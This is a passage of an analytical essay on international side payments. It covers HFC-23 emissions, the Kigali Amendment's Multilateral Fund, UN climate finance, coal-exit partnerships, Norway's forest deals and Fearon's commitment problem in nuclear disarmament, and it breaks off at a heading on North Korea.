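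The gap has not closed. The industry briefing *Trends in HFC-23 By-Product Emissions from HCFC-22 Production* notes that since January 2020 the Montreal Protocol has required countries to destroy HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production as far as practicable. Yet in November 2025 the treaty's expert panels told governments that atmospheric measurements still implied emissions 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year higher than known sources could explain. They had found no new industry that could account for the difference. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel noted that the timing coincided with the end of the CDM credits in 2015, but warned that any link would be speculative.

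TEAP was right to be careful, since the loss of income could explain why a factory stopped burning its waste but not why a government reported that the burning continued. The credits may also have helped keep the reports accurate, because the CDM required an independent auditor to check a factory's destruction of HFC-23 before it could receive credits. The reported figures agreed with the air measurements from 2009 to 2012 and diverged as the credits ended.

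Governments have been reluctant to pursue the matter, and more than a decade after the gap opened, no country has had to account for it. In 2025 one delegation wanted the panels to provide more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China, but others objected to naming a region and the request was dropped. When governments met again in Kigali in November 2026, they adopted a decision that encourages countries to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on air measurements and asks the scientific panel for more analysis. The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations, which might have helped locate the source.

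### Market price or audited cost

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that tighter caps could not have solved the underlying problem. Suppose a company is considering a factory that would lose €1 million a year without credits and make €5 million with them. The Board would prefer that the factory not be built, and may announce that it will give the company no credits. But once the factory is venting gas, the Board does better to pay for the gas to be burned than to let it escape. The company can foresee this, so it builds the factory. Calel finds that repeating the game does not help, because a company that always builds always gets its best result.

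In practice the Board refused to admit new HCFC-22 factories, which left them free to vent their HFC-23. Calel had expected the Board to give in to prevent this venting, so it was more resolute than the model predicts.

Paying only the cost of destruction largely removes the incentive to make more waste. The factory that would lose €1 million without credits would still lose about that much, because it would spend the grant on equipment. The factory in the table would receive about $13.6 million once and a little for upkeep, instead of €58.5 million every year. Calel suggests paying for such cuts through a multilateral fund if the Board cannot make its refusals credible, and Munnings and colleagues also see clear advantages in financing the equipment directly.

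Direct financing has two drawbacks. Governments have to provide the money without getting credits in return, whereas the CDM attracted companies that needed credits for their own compliance. And once a factory has the grant, it has little reason to keep destroying its HFC-23 unless the law requires it. Unlike the closed CFC plants in Russia, an HFC-23 incinerator needs checking for as long as the factory operates, because the owner can switch it off between inspections.

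## The Kigali Amendment and the smaller fund agreed in 2026

When governments decided in 2016 to limit HFCs in general, they used the Multilateral Fund instead of going back to carbon credits.

### From ozone to climate

The ozone treaty had helped create the problem by pushing manufacturers towards HFCs, and by 2016 global use of them was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the agreement's tenth anniversary, cites a projection that without limits, yearly HFC emissions would have almost tripled, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

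HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, so governments needed a legal basis for adding them to an ozone treaty. They found one in the Vienna Convention of 1985, which obliges its members to protect health and the environment and also covers changes to the climate that affect the ozone layer.

The better reason for controlling HFCs under the Montreal Protocol was practical. The UN climate treaties cover emissions, and HFCs leak from too many refrigerators and air conditioners to inspect. The Montreal Protocol limits production and imports, which officials can count. Substitutes already existed for many uses, and developing countries had ozone offices whose staff had spent years licensing imports of similar gases.

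Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, after seven years of talks and an all-night final session. If every country complies, it should prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. In 1990, the United States had feared that the Fund would lead to payments for climate change. This had now happened, though on a far smaller scale.

### Three timetables

Each country must cut its use of HFCs by a set percentage of its baseline.

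| | First limit | Final cut | Date of final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialized countries | 2019 | 85% | 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% | 2045 |
| India and nine other developing countries | 2028 | 85% | 2047 |

Rwanda, which is on the middle timetable for cuts, must be 10 per cent below its baseline by 2029, 30 per cent below by 2035 and 50 per cent below by 2040, allAfrica reports.

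Besides India, the last group consists of Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Arab states around the Gulf. They had clear reasons to want more time. They are hot countries, and some substitutes work less well in extreme heat. Most Indians did not yet own an air conditioner, and India was still replacing HCFCs. Waiting would also let other countries pay for the early mistakes and bring down the price of substitutes.

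A later deadline lowers the cost of joining (c in the first section), so a smaller payment (s) is enough. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a cost of 100 postponed by four years is equivalent to about 82 today. The delay saves donors money but allows extra climate-warming emissions in the meantime.

Bargaining also won a few industrialized countries a slower start. In July 2026 Canada reminded other governments that these countries had chosen their own track in 2016, without any objective test, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026).

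During the talks, donors also offered money beyond their regular contributions for countries that would act early. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) describes six factory projects that this money paid for. Five replaced HFCs in refrigerators with isobutane or propane and made the refrigerators at least 10 per cent more efficient. The sixth, at the Chinese company Hisense Kelon, switched insulating foam to HFOs, a newer family of gases. The company found that it needed more of the new gas to keep the foam strong and that the gas cost more.

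### Baselines above actual use

For a developing country, the baseline is its average use of HFCs in three set years plus 65 per cent of its earlier HCFC baseline. Governments added the HCFC share because companies still using HCFCs might switch to HFCs before they could switch to something better.

The allowance turned out to be too large. The Environmental Investigation Agency calculates that in 2020 to 2022, the baseline years for most developing countries under the Kigali Amendment, these countries used an average of only 41 per cent of their HCFC baseline. Ethiopia's figures, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, show the effect.

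| Ethiopia | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Average HFC use, 2020–2022 | 229,385 |
| Allowance for HCFCs | 117,650 |
| Baseline | 347,035 |
| Proposed limit for 2029, 10% below the baseline | 312,332 |
| Actual use in 2024 | 199,749 |

Ethiopia could therefore use 56 per cent more HFCs in 2029 than it did in 2024 and still report a 10 per cent cut. Ethiopia is not unusual, as 61 of the 73 national plans that the Fund's Executive Committee had approved by late 2025 allowed a country to use more in 2029 than it had used on average in the baseline years.

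The defence is that these countries would have used even more without a limit. The Fund's staff told the Committee that measuring the plans against recent consumption would make almost all of them seem to harm the climate, and would ignore the emissions they avoid. That is a fair point for a country whose people are buying their first refrigerators, but it depends on the forecast of future use. All 11 countries on the middle timetable that submitted plans to the Committee in December 2025 predicted strong growth, yet five had used less in 2024 than in the baseline years.

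### Results after ten years

By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, allAfrica reports. China and India had ratified it. The 22 that had not included Iran, Iraq and Qatar, even though they had obtained the latest deadlines. They also included Kazakhstan, Monaco, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, which are all supposed to pay into the Fund.

The Committee had approved $174.5 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries. The Multilateral Fund's *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling* (2026) gives a larger total because it also includes funding for work such as preparation, energy efficiency and the disposal of old gas.

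So far the cuts look cheap. Projects approved up to the end of 2024 cost about $6.26, including agencies' fees, per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in the annual HFC use they are due to end. If the conversions last 15 years, the period ICF International used for earlier projects, that comes to about 42 cents a tonne. Companies still have to do much of the work, and some would have converted without the funding.

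HFC production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, and the world total fell in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat counts these declines among the amendment's main achievements, along with almost all parties meeting their first targets. The targets were not demanding for a country in Ethiopia's position, but some countries still struggled. The Environmental Investigation Agency found that the latest figures for 14 of 122 countries were above their baselines, 11 of them by at least a quarter.

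The timing of the fall makes it hard to credit the limits alone, because no developing country faced a limit until 2024. Companies may have been preparing for the limits. But 2022 was also the last year in which most countries could raise their baselines by using more, so some of the fall may be the end of a rush to import. The Environmental Investigation Agency found unusually large jumps in several countries' figures for the baseline years, but it attributes them mainly to unreliable data. Whatever the cause, the 2016 agreement repeated the weakness in the 1990 baselines.

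### The budget for 2027–2029

In this period the Fund has to pay for developing countries to finish giving up HCFCs by 2030, apart from a small allowance for repairs, while most of them also make their first cut in HFCs. In May 2026 the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel put the cost at $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. After donors objected, the panel lowered its estimate to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion.

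Governments agreed on $695 million for the fund in Kigali in November, the Ozone Secretariat reports. This is 41 to 57 per cent of what the panel said was necessary, and 28 per cent less than the $965 million for 2024–2026. Both totals include money left from earlier years, so neither is the amount donors agreed to give. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* sets out what made up the $965 million.

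| $ million | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contributions | 525.6 | 360 | −32% |
| Carried over | 428.7 | 335 | −22% |
| Interest | 10.7 | not listed separately | |
| **Total** | **965** | **695** | **−28%** |

New contributions, which better measure what donors are willing to pay, fell from $175.2 million a year to $120 million. The total budget is still larger than any before 2024, not adjusting for inflation.

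Donors had given their reasons in July. Australia and the United States said the last budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that any overestimate ended up as a large sum carried over. The figures support them on the amounts. Governments had told the Committee to commit the entire $965 million by the end of 2026, as far as possible. If the $335 million is what remained of it, the Fund used about $630 million in three years, and the new budget is about 10 per cent larger.

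Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon wanted a budget that matched the panel's estimates. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia thought even those estimates left out things such as digital tools and the handling of old refrigerant. Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, asked for "adequate and predictable" funding because "everything else depends" on it.

The two sides disagreed partly about why the money had not been spent. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes the large sum carried into 2024 mainly to the Covid-19 pandemic. The Committee also took until December 2024 to agree on which HFC costs it would cover, which probably delayed factory conversions for much of the next period. A factory that did not convert in 2025 still has to convert later, so slow spending does not prove that the need was small. In December 2025, the Environmental Investigation Agency called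 the unspent money a set of "missed opportunities".

Donors had a stronger case against the panel's method. Governments had asked it to estimate the cost of cuts from each country's baseline, not from actual use, so a large country in Ethiopia's position would appear to need money for a 10 per cent cut when it could comply without cutting anything. The panel also assumed that all 19 developing countries then outside the Kigali Amendment would join, and admitted to Japan that this was optimistic. Even the Environmental Investigation Agency, which wants faster cuts, asked only for a sum comparable to the previous $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

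The panel's range was therefore probably too high, but $695 million may still not be enough. The panel expects needs of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2030–2032 and $600 million to $700 million in the following three years. Work that the Fund cannot afford before 2030 will add to the 2030–2032 bill, and there may be much less unspent money to carry into the next budget. If donors again gave only $360 million and nothing remained to carry over, the budget would fall by almost half.

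### How reliable are the payers?

Donors have kept the Fund going for 35 years, through several recessions and many changes of government. Few promises of aid have lasted so long. But donors commit money for only three years at a time, while most developing countries have accepted limits that tighten until 2045. A country that joined in 2016 was therefore relying on future donor governments to keep paying.

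The United States is the clearest test because it has supplied about a quarter of the Fund's money since 1991 (Schonhardt 2025, *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol*). Its share for 2024–2026 was 22 per cent, or $38.5 million a year. In December 2023 it co-hosted a climate summit where governments celebrated the Fund's record budget, according to NS Energy's *US, China, and UAE convene summit to accelerate actions to cut methane*.

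Nineteen months later, Congress passed a law that let the White House take back tens of millions of dollars meant for the Montreal Protocol, much of it for the Fund (Schonhardt, *Congress puts Montreal Protocol funding on the chopping block*, 2025). That same week, House Republicans proposed spending nothing on the treaty the following budget year (Davidson, *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs*, 2025). The law allowed the White House to cancel the money but did not mean that the United States had missed a payment, and the House proposal was only a bill. Still, a recipient planning a factory conversion in 2025 had good reason to doubt that the largest donor would pay in full.

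The United States did not leave the treaty, and its delegates argued over the Fund's budget in July 2026. American companies have reasons to want the country to stay, since they sell equipment and substitutes to countries that are giving up HFCs. The US Chamber of Commerce lobbied for the laws that cut HFCs at home. Kevin Fay, who runs the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, an industry coalition, said the country also needed to keep supporting the international work. None of this compels the government to pay into the Fund, because other countries can buy American products without American grants.

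The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Latest rescissions bill finally kills spending on 1987 Montreal Protocol* argues instead that the payments should end because the world has almost stopped making CFCs, so the treaty's original goals have been met. This would be a good argument if governments had not since added new gases to the treaty. They took on new costs along with the new cuts, and developing countries accepted the limits on the understanding that the Fund would continue.

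If the United States kept its 22 per cent share of the new contributions but paid none of it, the Fund would lose about $79 million over three years, or 11 per cent of the $695 million. That would hurt the Fund but not close it. The loss would be harder to absorb if other donors used it as a reason to give less, a risk in any game of chicken.

Private donors could fill some of the gap left by a $166 million fall in new government contributions. In September 2026, a group of climate philanthropies, including the Sequoia Climate Foundation, set out to raise $100 million for HFC cuts and cooling, according to KT Press' *Ten Years After Kigali Amendment, the Race to Deliver on Sustainable Cooling* (2026). This money will not go through the Fund, so the Committee cannot promise it to a country in return for meeting its targets.

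## Money promised under the UN climate treaties

Governments limit HFCs through a treaty whose fund reimburses agreed costs. For carbon dioxide, rich countries have promised developing countries far larger sums but have not received binding caps on emissions in return.

### From incremental costs to $300 billion a year

Rich countries first promised this money in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of May 1992. In Article 4, they committed to paying the "agreed full incremental costs" of measures that a developing country had agreed with the treaty's funding body (United Nations 1992). Under the same article, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether rich countries deliver the money and technology. Negotiators had used much the same terms for ozone in London two years earlier.

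But the ozone money paid for cuts by fixed dates, and experts could estimate what those cuts would cost. Under the climate convention, developing countries promised to run climate programmes and report their emissions, but accepted no limit on them. Incremental costs are hard to bound when nobody has agreed what the money must achieve.

At a conference in Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. Governments formalized the goal in Cancún the following year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Far from meeting developing nations' needs*, and set up the Green Climate Fund to distribute part of the money. Rich countries made their promise "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation", but they did not define "meaningful" or say how many tonnes of emissions a given sum should prevent.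 An early draft of UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) repeats the phrase.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, every member, rich or poor, agreed to submit a climate pledge, but each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Rich countries again accepted a duty to provide finance. In 2024 governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had said they needed $600 billion or more, and several of their negotiators called the result "too little, too late".

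### Projects and conditional pledges

The main international climate funds have approved 3,914 projects worth $42 billion since 2008, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). Grants make up 57 per cent of that money, and the Green Climate Fund accounts for nearly half of the total. A typical project might build a solar plant or protect a coast from flooding. The fund can stop paying if the project goes wrong, but not if the country's emissions rise elsewhere. The Multilateral Fund had the same problem when it paid for work at individual factories, until it made national agreements. The Green Climate Fund cannot easily do the same, because most of its recipients have no binding national cap for an agreement to enforce.

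Many developing countries have tried to link emissions limits to foreign support themselves by submitting two targets, one that they intend to meet alone and a stricter one that depends on that support. In its 2022 plan, Indonesia promised to keep its 2030 emissions about 32 per cent below its own forecast of 2,869 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 43 per cent below with international help. The help was therefore supposed to cut that year's emissions by about another 325 million tonnes.

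This resembles an offer to sell with no price. No donor signed an agreement to pay a set sum for those 325 million tonnes, so if Indonesia fell short, it and the donors could blame each other. Another difficulty is that if the forecast was 10 per cent too high, some 287 million tonnes of the promised cut would have happened without any effort.

Conditional targets are still useful as a signal that a government would do more if it could afford to. But even the conditional plans fall well short. Guterres (2026), in *Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres*, told leaders that national plans would deliver at best a third of the roughly 6 per cent yearly fall in emissions that the world needs.

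### Did rich countries deliver $100 billion?

The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), the official count, shows that developed countries first reached the goal in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion. The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024. Argus Media breaks down the figures.

| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
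| Public money given or lent directly by governments | 50.2 | 43.9 |
| Public money through development banks and climate funds | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Export credits | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Private money raised with public help | 22.9 | 30.5 |
| **Total** | **132.8** | **136.7** |

Direct public money fell by $6.3 billion in 2024, so the total rose only because private investors and development banks supplied more. In *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, the campaign network Eurodad objects to this shift. The larger dispute is about loans. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* reports that $68.5 billion of the public money that year was loans and $29.7 billion was grants.

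Suppose a government lends a country $100 million for 20 years at 2 per cent interest, and the country would otherwise have borrowed at 6 per cent. The country saves $4 million a year, which is worth about $46 million today, and then repays the full $100 million. The official count includes all $100 million, but the side payment (s in the participation condition) is only $46 million. A loan at 6 per cent would add the same amount to the official count but contain no side payment. About a quarter of the loans that governments made directly were on terms no better than the market offered.

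Counting loans is fair if the purpose is investment, because a loan may make a wind farm possible where the government could not otherwise borrow at a reasonable rate. If the purpose is to persuade a country to accept a costly limit, the amount it does not have to repay is a better measure. By that measure, rich countries have provided much less than $100 billion a year.

Providers also count money before they pay it. In *The Climate Finance Files*, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) traced promises to payments and found that $60.4 billion was paid in 2024, compared with $101.6 billion in the official figure for public finance. Of the gap, $11.9 billion was missing from the providers' own project records, and commitments exceeded payments by $29.2 billion. About half of that $29.2 billion is money due later, as expected when promises are growing. Four development banks publish no payments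 for individual projects, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than $60.4 billion.

Low-income countries received only 7 per cent of the 2024 total. This is a serious failing if the money is meant to help those who suffer most from a problem others caused, but less clearly so if it is meant to reduce emissions, since middle-income countries such as India and Indonesia burn far more coal. Rich countries have used one headline figure for both purposes, which makes it hard to judge whether they have achieved either.

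### The American withdrawal

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, for the second time. The same month, the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention and the Green Climate Fund. It had already cancelled $4 billion that earlier administrations had promised the fund but not paid.

Other donors have not filled the gap. Most countries' multi-year promises of climate finance expired in 2025. Ahead of COP31, the 2026 UN climate conference, Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that new promises of public money came to $11.7 billion a year, down from around $40 billion in recent years. Five countries had announced new multi-year plans, and the United Kingdom was the only major donor among them. Germany, France and Japan had yet to announce theirs, so actual payments may not fall as steeply.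 But Rivera and colleagues calculate that 64 per cent of the money governments gave or lent directly in 2024 came from countries that have since cut their aid budgets or plan to.

As with HFCs, a recipient has to plan for decades on the strength of promises that last only a few years.

### Who should pay into the Green Climate Fund?

A formula sets each donor's share of contributions to the Multilateral Fund, while each contributor to the Green Climate Fund decides how much to give. In 2026 the United Kingdom halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund for the current funding period. When the fund's board met in Tajikistan that summer to plan the next period, 2028 to 2031, donors pressed for more countries to contribute.

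*GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes the argument over who should pay into the Green Climate Fund. It was written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours developing countries' positions. Stéphane Cieniewski of France complained that five countries supplied two-thirds of the money and said he had to justify the expense to taxpayers. Japan wanted contributions from companies and philanthropists. Mohammad Ayoub of Saudi Arabia replied that the 1992 convention obliged developed countries to cover incremental costs. Germany's Annette Windmeisser told poorer members that rejecting new sources of money would "make your countries poorer". Pakistan's representative accused Germany of "divide and rule".

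Western governments particularly want money from countries that have grown rich since negotiators drew up the 1992 lists, such as China and Saudi Arabia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). They have a reasonable case, since the world's second-largest economy and several wealthy oil exporters have no duty to pay. But these countries already pay something. OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* attributes $20.8 billion of the $71.3 billion in climate finance from development banks in 2024 to developing countries, as shareholders in those banks. The newly rich countries object less to contributing than to being required to, and poorer countries fear that rich ones would use the extra money as a reason to give less.

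The board put off the substance. It removed the disputed policy from its decision but opened the fundraising meetings to "all potential contributors".

### The conference in Antalya

Governments met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 but failed to agree on the main political statement, the Antalya Pact. Stiell (2026), head of the UN's climate secretariat, confirmed the failure in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the final text. According to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), the objectors included Panama and the Marshall Islands, and the central dispute was whether to repeat an earlier commitment to move away from fossil fuels.

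Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for insisting on that commitment and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Business Standard also reports that India and China had agreed to it with reservations. Third World Network's account of the closed meetings relies on unnamed sources, but the public record supports the basic point that the final objections came from countries that wanted stronger language on fossil fuels, not from those that wanted more money.

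More finance might have won over some poorer countries, since developing countries often argue that they cannot accept stricter deals while rich ones break their financial promises. It probably would not have persuaded the large oil exporters. Saudi Arabia could lose far more if the world stopped buying oil than the climate funds could pay, so no realistic payment would make it better off joining a stricter deal than staying out.

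Governments adopted 46 other decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. They agreed on a work programme on finance for 2027 and 2028. They also agreed on arrangements for the Adaptation Fund, which helps countries cope with climate change, to serve only the Paris Agreement. They did not set a baseline for their promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035, so the amount required is still unknown. They noted that 119 countries had requested $2.8 billion from a newer fund for climate damage. Donors had paid $446 million into that fund by early 2026.

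### Paying countries to leave coal

Some donors have tried narrower deals called Just Energy Transition Partnerships, in which a group of rich countries offers one coal-dependent country a package of finance to speed up its move to cleaner power. Grants make up only a small part of the first three packages.

| | South Africa | Indonesia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2021 | November 2022 | December 2022 |
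| First offer | $8.5 billion | $20 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Grants in the first spending plan | about $330 million | about $295 million | about $320 million |
| Grants as a share of the offer | 4% | 1.5% | 2% |

Half of the money offered to Indonesia and Vietnam was private money that banks would try to raise. Most of the rest was loans, which suit a new wind farm because it will earn money to repay them. They are less suitable for closing a coal plant, because the owner loses income and workers lose their jobs. Eskom, South Africa's state power company, was already heavily in debt.

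Eskom shut its old Komati plant in October 2022, but it had planned the closure before the partnership. The World Bank provided $497 million, mostly in loans, to convert the site to renewable power and help workers. South Africa then suffered its worst power cuts on record, and Eskom decided to run three other ageing coal stations until 2030, years later than planned. The government had estimated its transition would need about $98 billion over five years, so the original $8.5 billion covered around 9 per cent.

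Indonesia chose a 660-megawatt plant, Cirebon-1, as its test case. The Asian Development Bank planned to refinance it with $250 million to $300 million so that it could close in 2035 instead of 2042. At three-quarters of its capacity, the plant would emit about 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 28 million over those seven years. Even if the entire sum had been a grant, avoiding those emissions would have cost only $9 to $11 a tonne, assuming that clean power replaced the plant.

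But in December 2025 the Indonesian government abandoned the plan, arguing that the plant was still fairly new and that closing older ones would be better. By then, neither Indonesia nor Vietnam had closed a coal plant early under its partnership. The United States had withdrawn from all three deals in March 2025, though the other donors stayed.

The partnerships may still help by financing the power lines and renewable plants that a government needs before it can safely close coal plants. Their results also look worse because they are only a few years old. But donors paid Russia's CFC producers to close plants, while most of the money in the coal deals pays for construction. A country can borrow for a solar farm and still burn as much coal as before.

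### Norway's payments for forests

Norway has come closer to paying for results. Clearing a forest releases the carbon in its trees, and satellites can measure how much land people clear. In 2008 Norway offered Brazil up to $1 billion by 2015 for reducing deforestation in the Amazon. It made Indonesia a similar offer in 2010. Both deals valued avoided emissions at $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

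Brazil compared the area of forest cleared each year with the average over an earlier ten-year period. It assumed that clearing a hectare releases 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so each spared hectare was worth $1,835 at Norway's price of $5 a tonne. In 2009 people cleared about 7,500 square kilometres, compared with an average of 19,500. The difference was 1.2 million hectares, or 440 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth $2.2 billion. That was more than twice what Norway had offered for the whole period to 2015, so Norway paid far less than $5 for each tonne Brazil could claim.

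It is unclear how much of the improvement Norway caused. Before its first payment, yearly clearing had fallen by more than half, from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 12,900 in 2008. Brazil had expanded protected areas and used satellite images to guide inspectors to illegal clearings. Clearing fell further, to 4,600 square kilometres in 2012, and Norway's money supported some of the work. But the timing suggests that the money rewarded and reinforced a policy Brazil had already chosen.

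In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's administration dissolved the committees that ran the Amazon Fund, which held the money, and Norway and Germany stopped paying. Clearing rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021. The same government had weakened enforcement, so the missing payments should not be blamed for most of the rise. Norway had kept to the principle of paying only for performance, but the threat of losing a few hundred million dollars did not change the government's policy. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the fund in January 2023, and clearing fell below 6,000 square kilometres in 2025.

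Indonesia banned new permits for logging and plantations in large areas of forest in 2011, as part of its agreement with Norway. *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective yet contribute little to Paris pledges* (2022), by Groom, Palmer and Sileci, compared similar forests inside and outside those areas. It estimated that the ban prevented 68 million to 87 million tonnes of emissions between 2011 and 2018, which would be worth $339 million to $435 million at Norway's price. The ban had no detectable effect on peat forests, where the soil holds even more carbon.

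Norway was slow to pay for results. Indonesia ended the agreement in 2021, complaining that the first such payment had not arrived. The two governments signed a new one in 2022, and Norway then paid $56 million for 11.2 million tonnes of emissions avoided in 2016 and 2017. Having to wait five years for payment can weaken a country's incentive to protect its forests.

Donors who pay for reductions must also choose whether to update the baseline they measure against. If the baseline is an average of recent years, a country that halves its deforestation and keeps it there eventually stops being paid, because the average falls to the new level. If donors never update the baseline, they go on paying for an old success. The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, launched in 2025 with $6.7 billion in pledges, avoids this choice by promising to pay for forest that is still standing. But the payments depend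 on the returns from its investments, and donors will eventually get back much of the capital.

### Why energy is harder than refrigerants

In their national plans, developing countries estimate their climate needs at $455 billion to $584 billion a year, according to the final draft of the failed UNFCCC text from Antalya. One year of those needs is 100 to 130 times the total the Multilateral Fund has ever approved.

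The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Countries estimated their own needs, which include sea walls and other protection as well as emissions cuts, and they would have made much of this investment in some form anyway. Clean energy can have a negative incremental cost, and Stiell notes that over 90 per cent of new renewable projects generate electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels do. Climate finance of all kinds already averaged $1.9 trillion a year worldwide in 2023 and 2024, according to Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026). Subsidies matter most for problems that cheap renewables do not solve, such as closing a coal plant with decades left to run or replacing a mining town's income.

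Even so, the difference in scale changes what donors can offer. For ozone, they could cover most of the agreed cost of a conversion and ask for a national limit in return. They have never come close to covering the cost of replacing a large country's energy system, so they are in a weak position to demand a cap. Having many recipients adds to the problem, because the price one country obtains becomes the starting point for negotiations with the next.

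Countries also lose little by staying outside the climate treaties. The Paris Agreement has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, and one would be hard to design because almost every product takes energy to make. The European Union now charges importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. But the charge depends on the product's emissions, not on whether the seller's country belongs to the treaty, and many developing countries oppose it as unfair. In the participation condition, the loss from staying outside (t) is therefore close to zero, so payments have to provide nearly all the incentive to join.

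### Did finance bring countries into the Paris Agreement?

Before the United States left, every UN member except Iran, Libya and Yemen had joined the Paris Agreement. Its defenders can argue that finance made this possible. Developing countries had refused limits under the Kyoto Protocol, and many would have resisted a treaty that asked them for pledges without again promising money. By November 2026, 167 parties had submitted new pledges and 140 had filed their first regular reports on emissions and policies. Stiell credits UN climate cooperation with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C, if countries carry out their current pledges.

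This argument is stronger for participation than for emissions. Falling prices for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries explain some of the improvement in expected warming, and the 2.6°C figure assumes that governments will keep promises nobody can enforce. Joining required little of governments because each set its own target, so even a modest payment could persuade them to join. But members stayed when rich countries missed the $100 billion goal in 2020 and 2021, which suggests that most had not joined mainly for the money.

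Finance probably helped to secure a treaty in which nearly every country reports its emissions and its plans. The ozone treaty also began with weak terms, and its members tightened them as substitutes became cheaper. Climate negotiators could do the same, but they would have to offer money for specific limits, and donors are now reducing the money available.

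## Payments to give up nuclear weapons programmes

A government that closes a coal plant or a refrigerant factory gives up income, but one that ends a nuclear weapons programme also gives up military power, and with it some of its ability to make the payers keep their word. A developing country can delay its cuts if its ozone grant fails to arrive, whereas a state that has already handed over its last warhead can no longer delay disarmament in response to a missed payment.

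### Promises to a weakened state

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when some bargain would leave both better off. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit to the bargain, because nobody can enforce it and one side will later gain by breaking it. This can happen when the states are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power.

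Suppose two rivals, A and B, divide something worth 100 a year, and B has nuclear weapons. The winner of a war would take all 100 each year from then on, but fighting would cost B 200. Both value next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, so 100 a year for ever is worth 2,000 today.

| | B keeps its weapons | B gives them up |
|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning a war | 50% | 20% |
| Value of fighting to B | 1,000 − 200 = 800 | 400 − 200 = 200 |
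| Yearly share worth as much as fighting | 40 | 10 |

While B is armed, A has to let it have at least 40 a year. Suppose A gives it exactly that, B spends 5 a year maintaining its weapons, and A would pay 20 a year to be rid of them. If B disarmed in return for 50 a year, both would gain, because B would have 50 instead of 35 and A would give up an extra 10 to get something worth 20. But once B had disarmed, A could cut the 50 to 10, and B would accept that rather than fight. Even if A gave B the whole 100 in the first year and 10 a year after that, B's income would be worth only 290 in total, compared with 700 if it kept its weapons. So B refuses, although neither side has misunderstood or lied to the other.

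In Fearon's model, the side that is about to weaken prefers to fight at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are its rival's chances of winning before and after the change, δ is the weight on next year's income, and c is its own cost of fighting, measured in years of the prize. In the example the left side is 0.26 and the right side 0.005, so B would sooner fight than let A take its weapons. Fearon thinks that something similar contributed to the war between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939. Stalin wanted a few small islands, and the Finns were reluctant to give them up partly because he could have used them to press for more.

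A could pay B a lump sum of 500 in advance to make up for B's fall from 35 a year to 10, but B could then keep the money and rebuild its weapons. Exchanging a little at a time is safer. Fearon notes that this kind of bargaining fails only when the smallest possible transfer changes the balance of power abruptly. If B can hand over warheads one at a time, with a payment for each, neither side risks much at any step. But instalments cannot ensure that A keeps a promise that falls due after B has handed over the last warhead.

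### North Korea's plutonium freeze

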